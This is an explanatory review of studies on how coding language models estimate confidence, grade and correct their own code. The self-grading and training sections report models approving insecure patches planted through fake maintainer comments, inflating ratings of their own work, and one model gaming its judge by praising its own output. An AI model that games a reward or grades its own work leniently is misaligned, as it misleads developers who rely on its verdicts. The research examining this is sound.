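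CREDO's target for the model's confidence combines the result of the attempt with the success rate on the task. If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the success rate is 0.25. The target is then 0.625 for a successful attempt, halfway between 0.25 and 1, and 0.125 for a failed one, halfway between 0.25 and 0. CREDO also gives more weight during training to attempts whose result differed most from the model's confidence.

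The table shows average results on four sets of programming problems. Some models trained on code and others only on mathematics.

| Method | Trained on code: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Trained on mathematics: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.455 | 0.418 | 0.690 | 0.455 | 0.418 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.581 | 0.182 | 0.753 | 0.495 | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 0.553 | 0.075 | 0.815 | 0.502 | 0.228 |
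| CREDO | 0.600 | 0.064 | 0.850 | 0.504 | 0.138 |

The models trained on mathematics are the harder test because they had to judge code without having trained on it. All three solved about half the problems, so differences in accuracy can't explain why CREDO's ECE was less than half that of ordinary training. CREDO's ECE was still twice as high as when the training used code. Among the models trained on code, the difference in ECE between CREDO and RLCR is small enough to be chance.

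Discrimination improved as well. Among the half of its answers that each code-trained model was most confident in, 88.5% were correct for CREDO, 80.9% for RLCR and 79.7% for the ordinary model. CREDO also gave users hundreds of possible thresholds for accepting an answer, compared with between 10 and 17 for the written numbers.

The two tokens alone were not enough to achieve this. In one run, the researchers trained the tokens only through the reward, and the ECE on code was 0.187, compared with 0.052 for the full method. All these results come from one family of fairly small models, so they don't show how much the method would help a frontier coding agent.

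### Finding the doubtful lines

A developer can't use a single confidence score for a long program to find the mistakes in it. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to estimate which lines are wrong. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write functions, then asked stronger models to repair the failing ones with as few changes as possible. They counted the lines that the repair changed as wrong. In one function, the only mistake was a `>=`.

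Researchers trained a classifier on a language model's internal states to predict which lines of code are wrong. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers for every token. The classifier takes these lists from a middle layer, compresses each to 32 numbers, keeps the largest value in each position across the tokens of a line, and computes the probability that the line is right. They trained the classifier on lines already marked right or wrong, without changing the language model.

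The researchers couldn't see GPT-4o's internal states, so they gave its code to Qwen models and used the Qwen models' internal states instead. The table shows skill scores for judging lines of code, after rescaling.

| Signal | GPT-4o's code | Qwen 7B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Confidence the model states for each line | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Agreement with five other attempts | 0.13 | 0.13 |
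| Classifier on the states of a small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Classifier on the states of Qwen 7B | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The classifiers did best on both models' code, but their scores overstate how well they can locate a faulty line within a program. On the contest problems, which make up nearly half the data, the repairs replaced more than 40% of the tokens in a failing program. A classifier could therefore score well above baseline just by detecting that a program was wrong somewhere and assigning low confidence to all of it. Recognising the type of problem could also raise its score, since GPT-4o solved 85% of the short exercises but only 24% of the tasks from real projects.

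### Does a model know more than it reports?

A classifier may be able to detect from a model's internal states that its code is wrong even if the model doesn't "know" this. On code written by Qwen 7B, a classifier that used Qwen's own states scored 0.33, while one that used the states of a much smaller model, which had only read the code, scored 0.31. Most of the signal must therefore come from features of the code or the problem that another model can also detect, rather than from anything found only in the model that wrote the code.

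A classifier also learns from thousands of labelled examples, so it may compute something that the model itself never computes.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* provides better evidence that models have information their stated confidence leaves out. When a model writes its confidence as 0.9, it has also given some probability to 0.8, 0.7 and so on. For the model trained on code with a right-or-wrong reward, averaging over these possibilities instead of using the one number it wrote raised the average AUROC from 0.753 to 0.833, close to CREDO's 0.850, without any retraining. The model's probabilities therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the numbers it wrote. ECE fell only from 0.182 to 0.155, so CREDO's main advantage over this averaging method was better calibration.

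Signals from internal states weaken when the task changes. Gros and Devanbu trained classifiers on these signals without using code from real projects, then tested them on that kind of code. The skill score was at most 0.08 for GPT-4o's code and 0.04 for Qwen's, even after rescaling on the new data. The drop is partly because the classifiers could no longer raise their scores by recognising the type of problem. Agreement with five other attempts, which needs no trained classifier, scored 0.19 for GPT-4o's code and 0.13 for Qwen's on the same test.

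A classifier trained only on code could still rank correct answers above made-up ones on an ordinary-language task, with an AUROC of 0.72. But its confidences were too high, and rescaling them on that task gave a skill score of only 0.07.

Damani and colleagues had less success with a simpler classifier on the last layer of their ordinary model. On unfamiliar questions its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.68 for the RLCR model's stated confidence. The choice of layer may have contributed to the low score, since Gros and Devanbu got their worst results from the last layer.

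## Can a model grade its own work fairly?

Many systems let a model accept or reward its own work without any special training. A coding agent may review its changes before submitting them, and a student may ask a chatbot whether its last answer was right. A model grading its own work lacks the same knowledge it lacked when it wrote the work, and it tends to find the same wrong programs plausible. It may also rate work more generously because of where the work appears in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

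### The same patch in three places

The models wrote patches for issues in SWE-bench, and the benchmark's official tests decided which patches worked. A model then rated how correct each patch was, on a ten-point scale, in one of three arrangements:

- **Fresh conversation:** the user supplies the patch and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
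- **Same turn:** the patch and the rating are parts of one reply.

In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn as the rating. The chance of ranking a failing patch above a working one therefore rose from 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively.

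The ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which is especially harmful when a developer accepts every patch above a fixed score.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. According to the caption of its main plot, GPT-5 wrote and rated the patches, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches for comparison. In the text, the grader is Claude Sonnet 4. The inconsistency doesn't affect the fall from 0.99 to 0.89, because both figures come from a model rating its own patches, only in different arrangements. It does affect a second comparison, in which the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when another model's patch was presented as the grader's own reply. If the caption is right, that comparison also changed the grader, and Claude may simply have been the better one.

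In a broader test, Khullar and colleagues had each model rate its own patches and those of every other model, and the ratings rose most when a model rated its own. The full effect therefore occurs only when the model wrote the patch, even if the patch is placed in its earlier reply. Something in the text seems to matter, perhaps that a model assigns high probability to its own phrasing. A developer who tests a grader on a fixed set of other people's patches would miss this problem.

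Telling models who wrote a patch had little effect on their ratings. When the researchers showed models insecure patches in a fresh conversation and varied only the stated author, each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of models as judges of code, similarly found that naming a model or prompting the judge to favour its own work shifted verdicts less than a cue that favoured long answers.

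The researchers also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before it rated the security of code, but found no consistent change in the bias.

### How much does a fresh conversation help?

Khullar and colleagues recommend an easy remedy, which is to judge the patch in a new conversation. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary reviews, where the grader has to find specific mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude then reviewed the material, either in the session that had produced it or in a new one. Its F1 score for finding the errors was 27.1% in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

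This is weak evidence against the bias. With only 30 pieces of work, the study could have missed a modest effect. The fresh reviewer was also at a disadvantage because it didn't see the original request. Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because its records might not have been genuine model output, and could not verify the others. The errors were also planted, whereas Khullar and colleagues studied mistakes the models had made themselves.

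A fresh conversation does not guarantee a good grader. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewing copy also started afresh, yet it could barely tell working patches from failing ones. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Khullar and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench issues that a weaker model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to solve | 100 random tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro |
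| How the model made the patch | In one attempt, without running anything | Over many steps, in up to about 15 minutes |
| What the grader saw | The issue and the patch | The issue, the patch and the project's files |
| AUROC in a fresh conversation | 0.99 | 0.51–0.58 |

The gap more likely comes from how the models made the patches than from what the grader could see, because the grader with more information did worse. A patch written in one attempt may refer to a function that doesn't exist or address only half the issue, and a grader can spot such failures by reading the patch. An agent can find and fix many of these mistakes before it submits, so its remaining failures look more like working code.

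Task selection probably matters too, though its effect is harder to predict. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model had failed, which removed the easiest ones and should make grading harder. But SWE-bench uses public fixes from well-known projects, so a model that saw a fix in training could recognise a correct patch without working out whether it fixes the issue. Neither paper tests these explanations.

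The 0.99 may also not hold more widely. A reader of the online summary of *Self-Attribution Bias* noticed that average ratings in fresh conversations differed little between the models that wrote the patches, and that almost every grader seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Ratings that tracked correctness closely should normally favour the stronger model. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is still good evidence that the arrangement matters, but 0.99 is a poor guide to how well a model will grade an agent's work.

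### Preferring one's own answer

Self-attribution bias concerns how a model judges the same text in different places, whereas self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text when comparing two. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use "self" only to mean the same underlying model, without implying that the model has any idea of itself. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other text with some success. When they trained models to get better or worse at this, the strength of self-preference rose and fell with that ability.

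Those experiments used news summaries, whose quality is partly a matter of opinion. Code allows a clearer test because researchers can run both programs and check whether the preferred one was better.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks included short Python problems with thorough tests. Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the answer that came first.

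Much of the self-preference was deserved. Models that wrote better code were also better judges of it, with a correlation of 0.90 across the eleven models. On the code and general-knowledge questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the largest judges were correct 81% to 89% of the time when they preferred their own.

Large judges such as Qwen2.5-72B chose their own program in roughly half to three-quarters of the cases where it was wrong and the other program was right. They did this less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

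Even these mistakes may not be favouritism. A model that failed a problem may not understand it well enough to recognise a right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. To separate the two explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the competing right answer, and had the judge choose again. The judge is biased only to the extent that it prefers its own wrong answer more strongly than the other model's.

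| Judge of Python programs | Average chance of choosing its own wrong program | Extra preference over another model's wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15% | 1 point |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 9 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41% | 8 points |

The eleven judges chose their own wrong program with an average probability of 33%, but only about 4 percentage points of this was extra preference for their own work. These figures average the probability behind each vote, so they aren't directly comparable with the counts of verdicts from Chen and colleagues. Across all nine datasets, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after the control. For GPT-4 on news summaries, the effect reversed, and it was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

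The bias that remains on code is modest but probably real, and it appears mostly in the larger models. The comparison is imperfect because another model's wrong program may contain a more obvious mistake than the judge's. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar.

They also found that reasoning did not consistently reduce the extra preference and sometimes increased it in Qwen models. This does not necessarily contradict the improvement that Chen and colleagues saw, because reasoning may help a judge reject wrong answers from any source without removing the small advantage the judge gives its own answers.

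Kaddour and colleagues' comparison of agents' patches shows that a difference in quality can look like bias. On 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, which would look like self-preference if Gemini hadn't also given GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT also solved more tasks in the full experiment, 35% against Gemini's 22%.

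Using a different model as the grader removes self-preference but doesn't guarantee better grading. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than variety. A different reviewer can also do harm, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found when GPT-5.5 reviewed and rewrote Claude Opus 4.7's programs.

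### What a grade is worth

Whether a grader is useful depends on how many mistakes of each kind it makes and on how good the work was to begin with. Let $a$ be the base rate of right answers, $f$ the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it catches. Of all the work, a fraction $a(1-f)$ is right and accepted, and a fraction $(1-a)(1-r)$ is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

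$$q = \frac{a(1-f)}{a(1-f) + (1-a)(1-r)}$$

The formula is easier to interpret as odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{1-f}{1-r}$$

A grader's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a factor that depends only on how often the grader rejects right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. If it rejects both equally often, the factor is 1 and its approval carries no information. If it rejects right answers more often than wrong ones, its approval lowers the odds that an answer is right.

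The table shows three imaginary graders, each judging one set of work that is 35% right and another that is 90% right.

| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers caught | Accepted work that is right, from 35% | Accepted work that is right, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 41% | 92% |
| 10% | 80% | 71% | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | 73% | 98% |

The first grader adds only a few percentage points in either case. On the weaker set, most of the work it approved would still be wrong, so its approval might falsely reassure a team. For 90% of the approved answers in that set to be right, up from 35% before grading, a grader that rejects 10% of right answers would have to catch about 95% of the wrong ones.

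The last grader's approvals are barely more reliable than the second one's, but it rejects half of the correct work. $q$ doesn't measure how much correct work a grader rejects, so anyone comparing graders has to look at $f$ as well.

The formula also assumes that $f$ and $r$ stay the same from one set of work to another. A grader that catches 80% of crude mistakes may catch far fewer of the subtle ones that a stronger author makes.

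### Checking an answer, marking a class and approving code

In the 2023 study, about 49% of ChatGPT's answers in shared chats were correct. When GPT-3.5 judged its own code, it rejected 7% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. If ChatGPT had judged its answers at the same rates, a student who asked whether an answer was right and got a "yes" would have seen the chance that it was right rise from 49% to 50%.

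Newer models are better judges, but Khullar and colleagues found inflated ratings when the model was asked to judge its answer in a follow-up question in the same chat. The student can avoid this by pasting the question and answer into a new chat. That won't help if the model doesn't know a definition, so the textbook is still the better check for a question about errors and failures.

Automatic marking becomes self-grading when a student hands in work that the marking model wrote. The model receives the submission as the user's text, which should avoid self-attribution bias, and any self-preference is likely to be small compared with the model's ordinary mistakes. In Jin and Chen's shortest test of GPT-4o, the model rejected 26% of correct short programs and accepted 2% of buggy ones. At those rates, if 70 students in a class of 100 had written correct programs, it would fail about 48 students,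 including about 18 whose programs were correct. Nearly all its passes would be right, but a teacher would have to check every fail.

A marker can also be too lenient. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports that GPT-4-turbo, the best of eight judges, passed half of the wrong functions. Most of the functions in that study came from language models, whereas most of Jin and Chen's bugs were planted. A marker that does well on planted bugs may therefore do much worse on submissions that students generated with a chatbot.

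Running tests is usually a better way to mark code than asking a model, but teachers have to check the tests too. The same study found that for 26 of 230 Java problems in a published benchmark, a function with an empty body or a fixed return value passed all the tests.

The most harmful mistake in code approval is to accept a dangerous patch. Khullar and colleagues planted comments disguised as maintainers' notes in project files to steer models towards insecure code. They kept the patches that followed the comments and asked models whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

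Suppose that half of all patches are insecure, and that a reviewer in a fresh conversation approves 5% of the insecure patches and 90% of the secure ones. About 95% of the approved patches are then secure. If the reviewer approves 25% of the insecure patches, as it might when judging its own earlier reply, only 78% of the approved patches are secure. The starting rates are invented, but the example shows how many more insecure patches could be approved when a developer asks for the review in the conversation that produced the patch.

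### Training on a model's own verdicts

Training is the riskiest use of self-grading, because the verdicts change the model that gives them. With the weakest grader in the table and a model that succeeds at 35% of its tasks, 59% of the approved attempts are wrong, and training makes these wrong answers more likely. Because the grader misses them, the share of wrong answers it catches can fall as training goes on.

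*RLSR* (2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A short program can check the answers, so the researchers could compare the reward the model gave itself with the reward it deserved. Early in training, the model became very good at rejecting wrong answers with all four judging prompts they tried. Later, the reward it gave itself could drift away from the program's result, and its real performance suffered.

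The model could learn from its own verdicts with the most robust prompt. The researchers had refined that prompt to reduce wrong approvals, which they could count because they had a formal check. A developer without such a check would have trouble finding a prompt like that or noticing that the rewards had drifted.

Self-judgement is safer as a small addition to a reward based on real outcomes. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent received its main reward for completing a task and a small extra one based on its own judgement of which steps had gone wrong. Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of these judgements rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. This shows that a model's self-judgement need not get worse when it is part of the training reward, but the tasks were household and shopping simulations, so the result may not carry over to code.

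*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond, with a judge model's assessment as part of the reward. The model being trained learned to raise its score by including praise for its own output. The researchers responded by basing part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence. This isn't strictly self-grading, since the judge may have been a different model, but a model that grades its own work could be influenced in the same way.

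### Are people any better?

Programming students overestimate their work too. *Exploring Students' Self-Confidence in Their Programming Solutions* (Strickroth, 2024) studied 371 first-semester students learning Java in Munich. Before seeing the result of an automatic test, they rated their confidence that their program would pass on a slider from 1 to 100.

| Type of test | Average confidence | Tests passed |
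|---|---|---|
| Syntax: is the code valid Java? | 87 | 89% |
| Function: does it behave correctly? | 81 | 51% |
| Both | 84 | 69% |

If we read the slider as a percentage, the students judged the syntax of their programs accurately, but their estimates of how often the programs would behave correctly were 30 points too high. Ordinary programming tools point out syntax errors as a student types, whereas a wrong result appears only when someone runs the program on an input that exposes it. Even when students chose the maximum confidence of 100, their programs passed only 61% of the function tests.

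The students' confidence was still somewhat predictive of passing a function test, with a rank correlation of 0.26, or an AUROC of about 0.64. This is somewhat better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for agents reviewing finished patches, though the students' exercises were far simpler. Most students took only a few seconds to set the slider, so their ratings reflect a quick impression rather than a careful review.

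People may be better than chatbots at learning from how a task went. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which people and four chatbots estimated their scores before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying drawings. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got about 14 right.

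Programming students did not clearly show the same restraint. Strickroth's students could request each function test twice, and in 264 cases they rated their confidence both times. About 94% of these programs failed the first test, partly because students whose programs passed had little reason to ask again. The students' average confidence rose slightly, from 79 before the first test to 82 before the second, and 56% of the programs passed the second test.

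## Can a model correct its own code without outside feedback?

Most of the Munich students who tested a program twice had already seen it fail once. A failed test is outside feedback, meaning information about an answer that its author didn't have to work out alone. A model can also revise with no such help, by rereading its answer, criticising it and writing a new version. Researchers use "self-correction" for both, although the results are very different. It helps to ask what the model receives before it revises, and what it still has to judge for itself:

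| What the model receives | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Only its own answer | Whether anything is wrong, what it is, and how to fix it |
| The output or error message from running the code | Whether the output is right, and how to fix the code if it isn't |
| Results of tests that the model wrote | What the results should have been, and the fix |
| Results of tests that somebody else wrote | The cause of the failure, and the fix |
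| A hint from a person | How to apply the hint |

The rewritten `oddOrPos` question in the 2023 study, which told ChatGPT to forget about null checks, belongs in the last row.

### When does revising help?

Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right, then reviews them all and revises the ones it judges wrong. It wrongly flags a share $f$ of the right answers, and revising a right answer breaks it with probability $d$. It flags a share $r$ of the wrong answers, and revising one of those fixes it with probability $c$. Its new accuracy is

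$$a' = a(1 - fd) + (1-a)\,rc$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive the review, and the second counts the wrong ones that the model both catches and fixes. With $f = 0.2$, $d = 0.5$, $r = 0.4$ and $c = 0.3$, a model that starts at 80% falls to 74.4%, while one that starts at 40% rises to 43.2%. Both review equally well, but the better model has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. Revision breaks even at

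$$a = \frac{rc}{rc + fd}$$

which is about 55% here.

A model's ability to detect wrong answers limits self-correction more than its ability to fix them. If the 80% model could fix every wrong answer it flagged ($c = 1$), it would only get back to 80%. If it flagged exactly the wrong answers and still fixed just 30% of them, it would reach 86%. A model that rarely flags its wrong answers also gains little, even if it fixes every one it flags. GPT-3.5 got about 43% of its programs wrong and rejected 7% of those when asked directly, so perfect repairs could have added only three percentage points.

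### Revision after the model's own review

An early paper, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), reported an average gain of about 20 points over seven tasks when GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 criticised and rewrote their own output up to four times. Two of the tasks involved code, but neither measured whether the code was correct. One measured the share of programs that became faster, which rose from 27.3% to 36.0% for GPT-4, and the other measured how many variables had suitable names.

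In one example, the model replaced a loop that adds the numbers up to n with the formula n(n+1)/2. Most simple programs can be made faster or more readable, so a reviewer can help without deciding whether anything is wrong. On mathematics problems the reviewer does have to decide that, and ChatGPT's score rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. Its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

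Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared revision with and without knowledge of the right answer. These are the shares of correct answers on two of their question sets:

| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds of its own review | After revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
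| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the revision as soon as an answer was right, which amounts to perfect detection of wrong answers. Earlier studies had reported gains obtained this way as self-correction. Without the key, every score fell. After one round, GPT-3.5 had dropped to 38.1% on the common-sense questions, so about half or more of its right answers had become wrong. None of the three review prompts the researchers tried on GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy on either set.

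A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. One task in *Self-Refine* asked for a sentence containing up to 30 given words, and revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues gave clearer instructions at the start, the model scored 81.8% in one attempt, and revision then lowered the score to 75.1%. Later researchers have taken this into account. For example, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses a generic review prompt so that the review can't add extra information about the task.

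None of these question sets contained code. But in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024, including studies of code generation, and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to review itself improves its answers in general. They attributed this to poor feedback, since models can usually revise well when the feedback is reliable. They made an exception for answers that split into easily checked parts, such as a list of politicians born in New York. Self-review doesn't always help even with such answers, since the small Qwen2.5 models in the word-list experiment gained nothing from filtering their own lists.

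### Errors that a model fixes only in someone else's text

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because nothing prompts it to use that knowledge. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these causes by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", in two positions. The error appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

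Tsui calls the difference a blind spot, and measures it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot, which is the relative drop in the share of errors a model corrects when they appear in its own reply instead of the user's message, averaged 64.5% over fourteen open models that had no training in long reasoning. If a model corrected 80% of the errors in the user's message, a blind spot of that size would mean it corrected only 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models must often have had the knowledge to correct the errors.

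The comparison is imperfect because the two versions differ in more than who made the mistake. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, whereas in the other version it continues a reply that may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these factors. A more important limitation for self-correction is that most of the errors were planted. When Tsui used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, moving them into the user's message led to a correction only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, as one would expect if models find their own typical mistakes plausible wherever they appear. The tests also covered mathematics, logic and facts rather than code.

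Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. In five ordinary collections of example replies, the typical reply contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that signal a change of course. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the blind spot by 76%, while many of the trained methods in Kamoi and colleagues' survey used 100,000 or more examples. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that such training works, but that no one has formally explained why writing a token makes its error harder to detect.

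Reasoning models have learned to interrupt themselves in this way, so the first answer a user sees from a current model may already be a revised one. This probably explains some of the benefit of reasoning in coding tests. Neither Tsui nor the other studies here counted how often a frontier model's changes of course fix its code and how often they break it. These models evidently still have trouble detecting errors, since the Claude 5.5 models that reviewed Django patches at high effort accepted about half of the wrong ones.

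### Trying again when the model is unsure

A developer could measure the model's uncertainty instead of asking it for a review, and have it start again when the uncertainty is high. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* with three small models of one to three billion parameters. They trained a classifier on each model's internal states to predict whether repeated attempts at a problem would behave differently from one another. While the classifier's score was above a threshold, the model kept writing new programs, with some randomness, up to a limit of five attempts. Under a second policy, the model tried again until its program passed the tests, regardless of uncertainty, with the same limit.

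| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Try again when unsure | Try again until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 38% |

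The uncertainty policy lowered accuracy in five of the six rows, as the abstract reports, and the test policy raised it by 6 to 26 points. (A third policy, which switched to a different way of choosing tokens when the model was unsure, lowered accuracy in four of six. The text at one point says five of six on HumanEval alone, but the table has only three such rows.)

The paper overstates these results when it calls uncertainty signals "actively harmful" when used alone. The researchers tested only 31 HumanEval problems, and Qwen and DeepSeek each lost just one. On the 155 BigCodeBench tasks, Llama lost five, Qwen lost six and DeepSeek gained nine, for a net loss of two. A fairer conclusion is that this signal didn't help. The one gain on BigCodeBench came from the model with the lowest starting accuracy, as the revision formula would predict.

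The success of the test policy is not evidence of self-correction either. The policy used the benchmark's own tests, which also decided the score, and a problem counted as solved if any of up to five attempts passed. Repeated attempts alone could therefore raise the score. Even so, Llama gained little on HumanEval. If each attempt had had an independent 39% chance of passing, Llama would have solved about 92% of the problems within five attempts. It solved only 45%, so it must have failed the same problems repeatedly.

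The paper's best measure of uncertainty has a similar flaw. It shares the name "P(True)" with the self-assessment, but Rakasi and colleagues compute it by running several programs through the tests and taking the share that pass. Its correlation with correctness, up to 0.84, is therefore not evidence of what a model can judge without tests.

### Repair after somebody else's tests

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) also gave models the full set of tests, but asked whether repairing a failed program is better than writing a new one. Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote Python programs. When a program failed, the model received an error message or a failing example, explained the failure, and wrote a repair. The tests detected the failures, and the models could not break a program that passed because the process stopped there.

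At best, repair still did only modestly better than fresh attempts when both used the same number of programs. On a set of contest and interview problems, GPT-4 did best when it started from many different first programs, evidently because a good first program mattered more than repeated attempts to repair a bad one. In relative terms, ten first programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 5% higher than 20 fresh programs, while two first programs with ten repairs each gave a pass rate 3% lower than 22 fresh programs.

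Knowing that a program fails doesn't reveal why, and GPT-4's explanations were often wrong. The researchers recruited 16 people to explain the failures of 40 of GPT-4's programs, then had GPT-4 repair the programs using either its own explanations or theirs:

| Problems | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 43% | 62% |
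| Interview | 19% | 46% |
| Competition | 4% | 15% |
| All | 33% | 53% |

GPT-4's explanations were clearly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human explanations. People expressed doubt in seven of their explanations, while GPT-4 never did. The same model did the repairs with both sets of explanations, so the difference in results came from the better explanations. GPT-4 could often fix the code once somebody had found the fault.

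### Running the code without any tests

Running a program gives a model some outside information even when nobody has written tests. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025) studied this in *DCP-Bench-Open*, using programs that state the rules of a puzzle or scheduling problem and leave a separate solver to find the solution. For a sudoku, the program would state that no row, column or box may repeat a digit. The researchers showed each model its program and the output, and asked it to approve or rewrite the program. With up to ten rounds, accuracy rose by more than 10 points for all five models.

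One reason may be that a completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Crashes are even easier to notice, and a single round of review removed many of them. Over 164 problems, GPT-5.1's crashes and other obvious failures fell from 19 to 5, and its wrong solutions fell too. Kimi K2's obvious failures fell from 37 to 16, but its programs with faulty rules rose from 17 to 31, so it gained only seven correct programs. This may not be an improvement for users, since a wrong schedule is harder to notice than an error message.

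The output also shows only how a program handles the data it received. Some problems had several sets of data, but the model saw only one. Even after the most thorough review, some programs that solved the visible set failed on every hidden one. Having a model write ten programs and choosing the most common solution worked about as well as review, and combining the two worked best, with GPT-5.1 reaching about 90%.

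### Tests that the model writes for itself

For most programming work, a model can write its own tests and run them. Running a test produces the actual result, but the model chooses the input and the expected result. Suppose it has written `largest` with the faulty starting value of 0. If it tests the list `[-4, -2]` with an expected result of -2, the test fails and exposes the fault. If the model overlooked negative numbers when writing the function, it may also leave them out of its tests, and every test will pass. Worse, if it wrongly treats 0 as the correct result for a list with no positive numbers, it will write 0 as the expected result, and the faulty function will pass even a test on negative numbers.

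A test adds evidence to the extent that the mistake in the code doesn't also affect the test. Models often write tests that share the code's mistakes. In the earlier comparison of explaining, coding and testing, the models' programs passed the tests the models had written far more often than the official tests.

The opposite mistake, rejecting correct code, is also common. The Qwen2.5 models' tests, for example, rejected most correct solutions. If a similar set of tests accepts 30% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, passing it multiplies the odds that a program is right by 0.30/0.05 = 6, which is strong evidence. Failing it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which is weak evidence. If 80% of a model's programs are right, about 75% of those that fail such tests are still right, so a model that tries to repair them is mostly changing working code.

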